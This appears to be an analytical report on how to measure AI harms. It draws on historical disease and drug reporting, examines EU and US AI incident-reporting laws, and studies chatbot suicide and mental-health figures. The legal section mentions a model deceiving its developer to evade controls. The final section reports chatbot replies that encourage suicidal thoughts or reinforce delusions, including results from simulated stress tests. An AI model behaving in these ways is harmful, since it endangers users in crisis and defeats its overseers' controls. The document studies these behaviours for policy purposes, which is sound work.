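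These differences are so large that only a badly wrong baseline could erase them. But the estimate rests on only about three serious crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. Single cities give much less evidence. In an earlier release, Waymo calculated that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars had then driven in Atlanta. Drivers with that risk would have no serious crash over that distance about 30 per cent of the time.

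The choice of baseline also depends on the question, as it did with Farr's healthy districts. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so it is a reasonable baseline for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic, but a lenient one for testing how safe a car could be.

### GitHub stars as a measure of exposure

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices of real people, have no measure of exposure equivalent to the miles driven by self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, using stars on the code-sharing website GitHub as a proxy for exposure. A star is a kind of bookmark. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake and voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every two years.

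After correcting for stars and media attention, the paper found a break in March 2022, followed by 43 months of elevated risk. It called this phase endemic and unmitigated, and attributed the break to the release of easy face-swapping tools such as Roop. But its appendix links Roop to a "viral explosion" in 2023, which is too late to explain the 2022 break.

Stars are a poor proxy for exposure. They measure programmers' interest in free tools, while many people make deepfakes with apps and websites that require no code. One fraudster can produce thousands of fakes from a single download, and someone who stars a project may never run it. The eight projects were the leading ones as of December 2025, so the index leaves out tools that were popular only earlier.

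This weakness affects the results. In a more detailed version of the analysis, February to September 2025 had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. But the star index had grown so much that the adjusted risk was close to average, and the rules labelled the period "rare, mitigated". The paper acknowledges that the index may have grown faster than the number of incidents.

Another problem comes from the risk score itself:

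risk score = log(observed incidents ÷ predicted incidents)

The prediction accounts for stars and searches, but it also includes a curve for the passage of time, which would absorb part of any steady increase in the harm deepfakes cause for a given amount of use. The score therefore measures departures from a trend rather than harm per unit of exposure. The paper reports a shift to higher risk across many different settings, but all of those checks used the same star data.

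Its claims about policy are weaker still. It credits an August 2020 TikTok policy with greatly reducing risk, based on a comparison of the three months before the policy with the three months after. At the time, the database recorded about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so the finding is probably based on one or two incidents.

The paper makes a better point about entrenchment, which is that some AI harms are harder to stop than those from self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped testing within days, and regulators knew whom to contact. Nobody can withdraw deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have copied. A good denominator would not make the software easier to withdraw, but it would show whether the harm was still growing. For sexual deepfakes made without consent, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, because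 the harm is now common enough to find that way. A survey of randomly chosen people supplies both the numerator (how many were harmed) and the denominator (how many were asked).

### Three denominators for clinical AI

Hospitals already track adverse events and keep detailed records, but AI in medicine is still hard to measure because it is unclear what counts as one use. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) sets out three possibilities.

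The smallest unit is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not anyone sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of these outputs. A larger unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter, meaning any visit or stay during which an AI system was active.

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients a year suffer a serious adverse outcome during encounters that involve AI. At the start of the second year, the hospital sets the software to recalculate risk scores twice as often but show doctors half as many recommendations. Patient outcomes stay the same.

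| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes | 100 | 100 |
| Model outputs | 4,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Adverse outcomes per 100,000 outputs | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Adverse outcomes per 100,000 assisted decisions | 200 | 400 |
| Adverse outcomes per 100,000 encounters | 500 | 500 |

The same 100 outcomes give three very different rates. Between the two years, one rate halves, another doubles and the third stays the same. A supplier who advertised the fall and a critic who publicised the rise would both be telling the truth.

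Santoro thinks assisted decisions could be measured if electronic records marked them consistently, but most do not. They are probably the best denominator for studying how doctors respond to advice. But they leave out patients the software should have flagged and didn't, because a decision is only assisted if the software makes a recommendation. Encounters include those patients. They give a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one, but they are the easiest to count and the least sensitive to changes in the software's settings.

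None of the three rates shows whether AI caused the outcomes. That would require a comparison with similar patients treated without AI. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. If a system served most patients slightly better and a small group much worse, the hospital's overall rate could stay level or improve.

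## Compulsory reporting, from infectious disease to AI incidents

Incidents involving self-driving cars are better documented than those involving other AI systems, mainly because companies have a legal duty to report crashes. Victorian Britain imposed similar duties for births, deaths and infectious diseases, and had to work out who should report, to whom, how quickly and at whose expense. Drug regulators later had to answer the same questions. The European Union (EU), California and New York have now passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but the definitions in these laws leave out most diffuse harms.

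### Penalties and certificates

For its first 37 years, civil registration in England and Wales relied heavily on registrars finding out about births and deaths for themselves. The 1836 Act named the people who should give information about a birth, but parents who failed to come forward generally faced no penalty. About 5 per cent of births went unregistered, according to *The Elements of Vital Statistics* (1899), a textbook by Newsholme, the medical officer of health for Brighton. Few deaths went unregistered, but many had a poor medical certificate of the cause or none.

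The Births and Deaths Registration Act 1874 required the nearest relatives who had been present at a death, or had attended the last illness, to inform the registrar within five days or risk a fine of 40 shillings. A doctor who had treated the person during their last illness had to certify the cause of death, and risked the same fine for refusing without reasonable grounds. Giving a false certificate could lead to a £10 fine or, in serious cases, seven years in prison.

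Doctors were not paid to certify deaths. Rumsey supported compulsory registration but called it "grossly unjust" to fine a doctor for withholding a certificate that nobody had paid for. He also complained that Parliament had not provided a qualified person to certify deaths that no doctor had attended. Some deaths still went uncertified in 1895, when doctors certified 91.7 per cent and coroners 6 per cent, leaving 13,173 without a certificate. The uncertified share was 0.7 per cent in London and 5.9 per cent in Herefordshire, and a third of uncertified deaths were of babies under three months old. When a death was uncertified, the registrar could accept the family's account of the cause. Newsholme suspected that this made consumption look more common in Wales than it was, because people gave that name to any wasting disease, especially one with a cough.

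Still-births remained unregistered. In 1893 a House of Commons committee warned that this seriously endangered children's lives, because little stopped someone from burying a baby born alive as if it had been still-born.

### Half a crown for each case

Death registers did not record illnesses that people survived. Rumsey had complained in 1859 that nobody published records even of the sickness that doctors treated at public expense, and the 1874 Act did not change this.

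Voluntary schemes had mostly failed. In 1857 London's medical officers of health asked 109 hospitals and dispensaries for regular returns of sickness. Usually fewer than 50 replied, some poor law authorities refused to take part, and the tables stopped before the end of the second year. A scheme in Manchester and Salford did much better and ran for nearly 25 years from 1860, but it did not lead to a national system.

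Compulsory reporting of infectious diseases began with local Acts. Bolton obtained the first in 1877, and other towns then tried different arrangements. Greenock required only the householder to report cases, while Manchester and Edinburgh required the doctor to do so. In Bradford, Norwich and Nottingham, the doctor gave a certificate to the householder, who had to pass it on.

The Infectious Disease (Notification) Act 1889 combined these approaches. The head of the family had to notify the district's medical officer of health on learning of the disease. If necessary, this duty passed to relatives, carers or the occupier. Any doctor attending the patient also had to immediately send a certificate giving the patient's name, the address and the disease. The local authority paid the doctor 2 shillings and 6 pence for a private patient and 1 shilling for a patient seen as medical officer of a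 public institution. Anyone who failed to notify could be fined 40 shillings. The Act applied at once in London, while other districts could choose whether to adopt it. By 1899 it covered more than five-sixths of the English population.

Doctors worried about confidentiality, because reporting a patient's illness to an official could look like a betrayal. Newsholme argued that compulsion was the solution, because a doctor might be accused of breaking professional secrecy for reporting voluntarily but could not fairly be blamed for obeying the law. Requiring the householder to report as well spread any resentment further. Critics feared that families who wanted secrecy would stop calling the doctor, but Newsholme saw little sign of this.

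The householder's duty to report was much weaker than the doctor's. It began only when the householder became "aware" of the disease, which required some medical knowledge, and prosecutors could rarely disprove a claim of ignorance. Householders almost never reported a case that a doctor had already reported.

The Act was also limited by the diseases it covered. It listed mainly acute and alarming ones, such as smallpox, typhus and scarlet fever. A local authority could add others if the central Local Government Board approved, but most districts left out measles and tuberculosis. In 1891–95 tuberculosis killed 2,123 people per million each year. Measles, whooping cough, influenza, diarrhoea and cholera together killed 1,873, and all the other diseases that officials classed as infectious killed 884. Newsholme calculated that abolishing tuberculosis would have lowered the general death rate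 from 18.74 to 16.62 per 1,000. The early reporting system was therefore strongest for diseases that caused visible outbreaks and weak for tuberculosis, which killed steadily and which people had grown used to.

The Factory and Workshops Act 1895 required doctors to report cases of anthrax and of lead, phosphorus or arsenic poisoning contracted at work, again for half a crown. It went further by also requiring employers to report how many people they employed each year, with details of age and sex. Inspectors could in principle calculate a rate of poisoning from the two sets of reports.

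### More reports, the same amount of disease

A new reporting duty usually makes a harm look more common. After the 1874 Act, the registered birth rate reached 36.6 per 1,000 in 1876, the highest on record and 1.2 above the average for the previous ten years. Newsholme attributed this to the law. Adding back a missing 5 per cent of births would have raised the earlier average from 35.4 to about 37.3, so better registration could account for the whole increase, although births may also have risen.

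Better certificates had a similar effect on particular causes of death. Deaths attributed to ill-defined causes fell from 2,104 per million people in 1862 to 849 in 1895, partly because the General Register Office had begun writing to doctors to clarify vague entries. It sent about 1,200 letters in 1881 and received 5,255 answers in 1895. As vague entries became rarer, more deaths were recorded under specific causes. Newsholme attributed part of the recorded increase in cancer to doctors no longer writing "abdominal disease".

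Arthur Ransome, who organised the Manchester scheme, had a way to estimate how many cases it missed. He collected deaths among the reported patients and compared them with all deaths from the disease. The method amounts to this formula:

estimated total cases = reported cases × all deaths ÷ deaths among reported cases

Suppose a town has 1,000 cases of scarlet fever a year and 50 of the patients die. Doctors report 400 cases, including 20 of the deaths, so the estimate of total cases is 400 × 50 ÷ 20, or 1,000. If a new law doubles reporting to 800 cases, including 40 of the deaths, the estimate is still 1,000. The rise in reports alone would look like an epidemic, while dividing all 50 deaths by reported cases would make the disease seem half as deadly, with fatality falling from 12.5 to 6.25 per cent.

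The method assumes that reported and unreported cases are equally likely to be fatal. If doctors mainly report severe cases, so that 40 of the 50 deaths are among the first 400 reports, the estimate falls to 500 and misses half the cases. The method also needs a second, nearly complete record, here the death register. There is rarely such a record to check AI incident reports against.

### What drug reporting misses

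Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects of medicines. It was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for most doctors, but manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about a serious and unexpected side effect.

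Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had measured how many side effects reporting systems miss. The median study found that 94 per cent went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. This range makes it very hard to estimate the true number of cases from the number of reports. Ten reports could mean about 56 cases if 82 per cent are missed, or 500 if 98 per cent are. Serious side effects were not reliably better reported. In some studies of general practice, 80 per cent of serious side effects went unreported, compared with 95 per cent of all side effects, but in several hospital studies the figure for serious ones was still about 95 per cent.

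A later review by Elena Lopez-Gonzalez, Maria Herdeiro and Adolfo Figueiras, *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009), examined 45 studies to find out why health professionals don't report side effects. In about two-thirds of the studies, under-reporting was associated with the belief that nobody could tell whether the drug was responsible, and in a similar share with the belief that one case could add nothing to medical knowledge. Better training may correct these beliefs when a side effect is distinctive, but when a harm is diffuse, both are nearly true for any single patient.

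Thalidomide's effects were so unusual that a few doctors could recognise a pattern. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among the older people who often take painkillers. A doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham and colleagues used the records of a large Californian health plan to compare users of different painkillers. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This total is approximate because it applies risks from trials to national use of the drug, but even the lower figure would be a very large harm, and individual reports had not settled whether the drug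 was causing it.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system with access to data on 100 million patients by 2012. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and health systems put their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. The FDA sends each of them the same analysis program, and they run it and return the results, usually as totals. Because the records show who received a drug, when, and which diagnoses followed, analysts can calculate events per person-day of use without waiting for anyone to suspect the drug.

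The blood thinner dabigatran was an early test of the pilot version. The FDA approved the drug in 2010 and then received many reports of serious bleeding. Mary Ross Southworth, Marsha Reichman and Ellis Unger described the pilot's analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. New users of warfarin, the older alternative, had bleeding in the gut or brain at 1.8 to 2.6 times the rate of new dabigatran users. Doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding and had little reason to report it, whereas bleeding on a new drug attracted attention.

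This comparison answered the false alarm well, but it did not adjust for differences between the patients. In a better-matched 2015 study of more than 134,000 older patients, led by Graham, dabigatran users had about two-thirds less bleeding inside the skull but 28 per cent more major bleeding in the gut. Active surveillance had supplied the denominator, but finding the increase in gut bleeding also required a careful comparison of similar patients.

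EU law also requires drug companies' periodic safety reports to include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people have used the medicine. AI developers have no general duty to report such figures. Health records also seldom show which AI systems a patient has used, so a system like Sentinel could not simply monitor chatbots the way it monitors drugs.

### Five AI duties

The EU's AI Act contains three relevant duties. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Articles 72 and 73 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or that serve as safety components of regulated products. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect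 on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing; the provider monitors performance continuously | None | The provider keeps the data | No duty to publish |
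| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
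| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |

According to the law firm Freshfields, an AI incident is serious under EU rules if the system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

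*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. For a death, suspicion of a causal link is enough. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because older rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.

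A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines under Article 55, with first reports due in 2 to 15 days depending on the outcome. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documents for at least five years. Reportable harm to health can be mental as well as physical.

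California defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

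A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's legislators agreed to amendments that brought their law close to California's but kept a shorter deadline. Either state can penalize a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the law, and New York can penalize repeated violations up to $3 million.

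### Did Article 73 start in August 2026?

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date given in many guides from early that year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the regulation does not delay.

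A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* adds that both articles became applicable that day to AI in many regulated products. The original Act would have given providers of such AI until August 2027, so the Omnibus seems to have brought their reporting duty forward while postponing nearly everything else.

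In practice, the duty may not yet apply to anyone. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, but the postponed part of Chapter III contains both the rules that define those systems and the duty of organisations using them to tell providers about serious incidents. Similarly, Article 72 requires providers to check their compliance with standards that do not apply yet, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report on before December 2027, though a regulator could reply that the legislators chose to leave Article 73 in force. The provider's argument looks stronger, since a duty needs a legally defined group to carry it out.

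Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. New copies of an old design can also remain exempt. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports criticism of this gap. The gap matters particularly for diffuse harms because the systems people have relied on longest may be the most entrenched.

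The Omnibus did not change the start date of the duty for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, so it is the EU's main AI incident-reporting duty in force. Under the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems built on their own general-purpose models will later report usually to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Omnibus also moves machinery to separate rules, to which the Commission must add equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by August 2028.

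### Harms that no definition covers

The hypothetical product in the first section caused 300 of the 2,300 cases of a serious outcome among its users. A provider looking at any one case would probably conclude that the product was not responsible, so it could review all 2,300 in good faith and never file a report.

The EU's duty to report depends on linking a system to an incident. Lowering the standard of proof would not solve the problem, because the provider would then have to report all 2,300 cases.

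California's law would miss this harm for a different reason. The 300 extra cases are six times its threshold of 50 people, but they do not come from a single incident or from any of the listed dangers. The law would also not cover a gradual loss of skill among doctors or pilots, or a small fall in hiring. New York's version has the same limits.

Discrimination is a partial exception. Suppose a hiring tool reduces the share of older applicants who get an interview from 10 to 9 per cent. Among 100,000 such applicants, 1,000 lose an interview, and none can tell from their own rejection that the tool caused it. The provider can find the pattern by comparing interview rates across age groups, and the breach of equality law could then be a serious incident under the AI Act. However, the European Commission's draft guidance would make only large-scale breaches of rights reportable (A&O Shearman,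 *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The Act's term "widespread infringement" also leaves out some diffuse harms, though it sounds suited to them. It covers conduct that breaks EU law and harms the collective interests of people in several countries, so it would not cover a lawful product that slightly raised millions of people's risk of depression.

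Even where a definition could cover a diffuse harm, a duty to report can give providers a reason not to look for it. A provider that never compares rates may never become aware of a problem, much as a Victorian householder could claim not to have recognised scarlet fever. The Omnibus lets more companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias, but the new permission expressly creates no obligation to do so. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which legislators postponed before it took effect, had the same weakness, because the 90 days companies had to tell the attorney general about discrimination began only when they discovered it.

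The denominator for such a comparison is often missing too. Santoro points out that nearly all the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but employers generally do not have to disclose when they use AI in screening. Vendors do not report how many decisions their tools affect, and counting the employers that use a tool does not show how many applicants it has assessed.

A few reporting duties are based on counts instead of individual incidents. California's companion chatbot law will require annual figures on referrals to crisis services, and New York asks employers filing layoff notices whether automation contributed. These requirements are closer to public-health surveillance, although neither can establish what would have happened without AI.

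### The case for keeping duties narrow

Cost is a reasonable argument against broader duties. Investigating an incident takes skilled staff, and a small company may have few. The European Union justified the Omnibus partly by saying that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisations.

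Over-reporting is another danger. An authority that receives thousands of reports of unrelated deaths and complaints may miss the few that need urgent action. A company may also look less carefully for problems if every ambiguous finding leads to a legal investigation. Both are good reasons to keep a high threshold for reports that require a response within days.

These objections are less persuasive against routine figures. A company that already counts its users to charge them or sell advertising could report the total every three months without deciding whether anyone had suffered harm. The cost would rise if regulators wanted ages, hours of use or separate figures for each version of a product, but the 1895 factory law shows that a duty to supply a denominator can be quite simple. The drug industry already does something similar on a much larger scale. Routine figures would also avoid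 the flood of doubtful cases, because nobody would have to judge causation case by case.

Companies may object that usage figures are trade secrets and that detailed reports could help attackers. California addresses these concerns by exempting incident reports from its public records law and publishing only anonymised summaries. Similarly, from 1889 the Local Government Board collected notifications from participating towns and sent them a combined table marked "not for publication". The table let medical officers watch for disease in other towns, but Newsholme wanted fuller and faster publication. His complaint also applies to AI. Confidential reports may help a regulator act, but outsiders need the underlying figures to check the regulator's calculations, as Neison checked Chadwick's.

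Newsholme also proposed a compromise between urgency and completeness. Germany and the Scandinavian countries required doctors to report some diseases immediately but let them report others weekly, and he thought a weekly or monthly return would be enough for tuberculosis. Pulmonary tuberculosis became generally notifiable in England in 1912. A similar system for AI would require urgent reports of acute incidents and periodic returns on exposure. The returns would not show who became ill, lost a job or stopped learning, so someone would have to compare them with health, employment or education records that AI companies do not hold.

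## Chatbots, suicide and mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT makes anyone more or less likely to become suicidal.

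| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

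### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged conversations that seemed to fit them. People could not have flagged these conversations by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

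The detection system misses some real cases and flags some harmless conversations. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 10,000 users express suicidal intent in a given week. The system finds eight of them and wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else, or seven people. It therefore reports 15 in 10,000, or 0.15 per cent, nearly half of them wrongly. If the false-positive rate doubled to 0.14 per cent, the reported figure would rise to 0.22 per cent without any change in the users.

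OpenAI does not give either error rate for its detection system. It warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

The case definition can matter even more than the errors. In an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations described by the medical information service epocrates, 0.21 per cent met a strict definition of a mental health conversation, which required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem. The share rose to 4.90 per cent under a broad definition that required only that the subject came up. The same classifier applied both definitions to the same conversations, so the definition alone produced the 23-fold difference.

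### A baseline for the 0.15 per cent

As OpenAI points out, emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are suicidal. The useful baseline is how many similar people would be suicidal in a given week without ChatGPT.

Existing surveys do not quite provide this baseline. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent is for a week, and comparing the two requires knowing how long people remain in that state. If a typical episode lasts one week, about 0.03 per cent of adults would be in one at any time, and ChatGPT's figure would look five times too high. If episodes last 20 weeks in total over the year, the baseline would be 0.54 per cent and ChatGPT's figure would look low. The two would match if episodes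 lasted about five and a half weeks in total.

Even that calculation assumes that everyone with a plan tells ChatGPT about it, which is surely wrong. ChatGPT's users also live in many countries, and their ages differ from those of American adults. A better baseline would come from asking users and non-users of the same age, sex and country the same questions about the past week. If some of the users agreed to share their conversations, researchers could also check how many suicidal people the detection system missed.

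### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has since said more about its safeguards than about how common these conversations are. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of the share in crisis. By September the total had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test of how well models reply in mental health conversations. At the earlier rate of 0.15 per cent, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week, though there is no particular reason to think the rate stayed the same.

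OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. These users spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures help measure exposure, but an average can hide a small group of very heavy users, and 2 per cent of a very large number of teenagers is still a lot of people.

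In 2025, OpenAI's rival Anthropic classed 2.9 per cent of conversations with its chatbot Claude as affective, meaning that people wanted emotional support, advice or company (summary reprinted in Continuing Ed Update, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, 2025). Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent. These are shares of conversations, whereas OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is a share of people, and most affective conversations do not involve a crisis. The figures therefore can't show which chatbot has more users at risk. Anthropic also found that its human raters had trouble agreeing on exact topics, because one conversation about work could include career coaching, a quarrel with a colleague and signs of burnout.

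### From a monitoring question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether chatbots in the United States were becoming more dangerous to suicidal users. They began by fixing four things:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and conversational AI systems
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the system encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them
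- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, with 2024 compared against 2025

Harm here means a bad reply from a chatbot, whether or not the user was hurt afterwards. This makes harm easier to identify, because nobody has to prove what caused a death.

The method ranks evidence in four tiers. Direct measurement is best, followed by combining partial sources and then by asking experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found no direct count, so they combined partial sources.

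They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were in the United States. To include other chatbots, they scaled up the US figure using OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, or about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

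Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's published tests that 60 per cent of replies were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. A rough reconstruction, which assumes that the number of users grew steadily during 2025, shows how these percentages produce the year's total of bad replies.

| Period in 2025 | Relevant conversations | Share with bad replies | Conversations with bad replies |
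|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| Whole year | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

For 2024, 60 per cent of 4 million conversations gives 2.4 million with bad replies. The number of conversations with bad replies therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share of all conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The last step is to classify this pair of trends.

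| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The result is "Mitigating", which means each conversation is becoming safer while more people are exposed. To allow for error, the method draws many random values around each estimate, with an assumed error factor of two for the harm figures and 1.5 for the exposure figures. "Mitigating" got a weight of 58.6 per cent, "Escalating" 9.8 per cent and "Unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent. These error factors are rough judgements, so the weights are much less precise than they look.

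News databases could not have produced this result. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual suicide for 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, and the estimated number of harms rose from two to at least 10,014. Much of that increase came from an entry about OpenAI's disclosure of figures on distress, which made it look as if the company had caused a sudden rise in distress.

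### Testing the estimate

Assuming a constant share of 0.15 per cent does not affect the rate of bad replies, because the numbers of relevant conversations and bad replies are both multiplied by that share. If the true share had been 0.3 per cent in 2024, there would have been 8 million relevant conversations and 4.8 million bad replies that year, and the rate would still be 60 per cent. The assumption does affect the totals and the growth in exposure, though the share would have had to fall by two-thirds between the years to cancel that growth.

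The user numbers are almost certainly too high. Parikh and colleagues report a survey in which 57 per cent of US adults, or roughly 150 million people, used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Even with teenagers added, this is well below 243 million weekly users. Scaling up by web traffic probably counts people who use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini twice. If using several chatbots became more common, this double counting would also exaggerate the growth in exposure.

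The only evidence that the rate of bad replies fell is OpenAI's grading of its own models. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 60 per cent does not measure how often the models fail real suicidal users. The figure also covers early 2024, before the release of GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison. A reply that falls short of OpenAI's standard could be dangerous or could merely omit a recommended step.

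OpenAI's other results suggest a smaller improvement than the estimate assumes. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The estimate assumes a reduction of two-thirds, from 60 to 20 per cent. In October, clinicians compared replies about suicide and self-harm and found 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The estimate assumes 87 per cent fewer. Starting from 60 per cent, the reductions OpenAI reported give rates of 45 per cent for August and September and 29 per cent for October to December. The rate for 2025 would then be about 46 per cent instead of 33, with 5.5 million bad replies instead of 4 million. This would still count as "Mitigating", but less clearly.

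Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some uncertainty would remain no matter how many replies OpenAI tested.

Outside testing also suggests that models have improved. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, though some still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access, but Transluce did its own grading. It could test the older models only through the developer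 interface, not in the apps most people had used.

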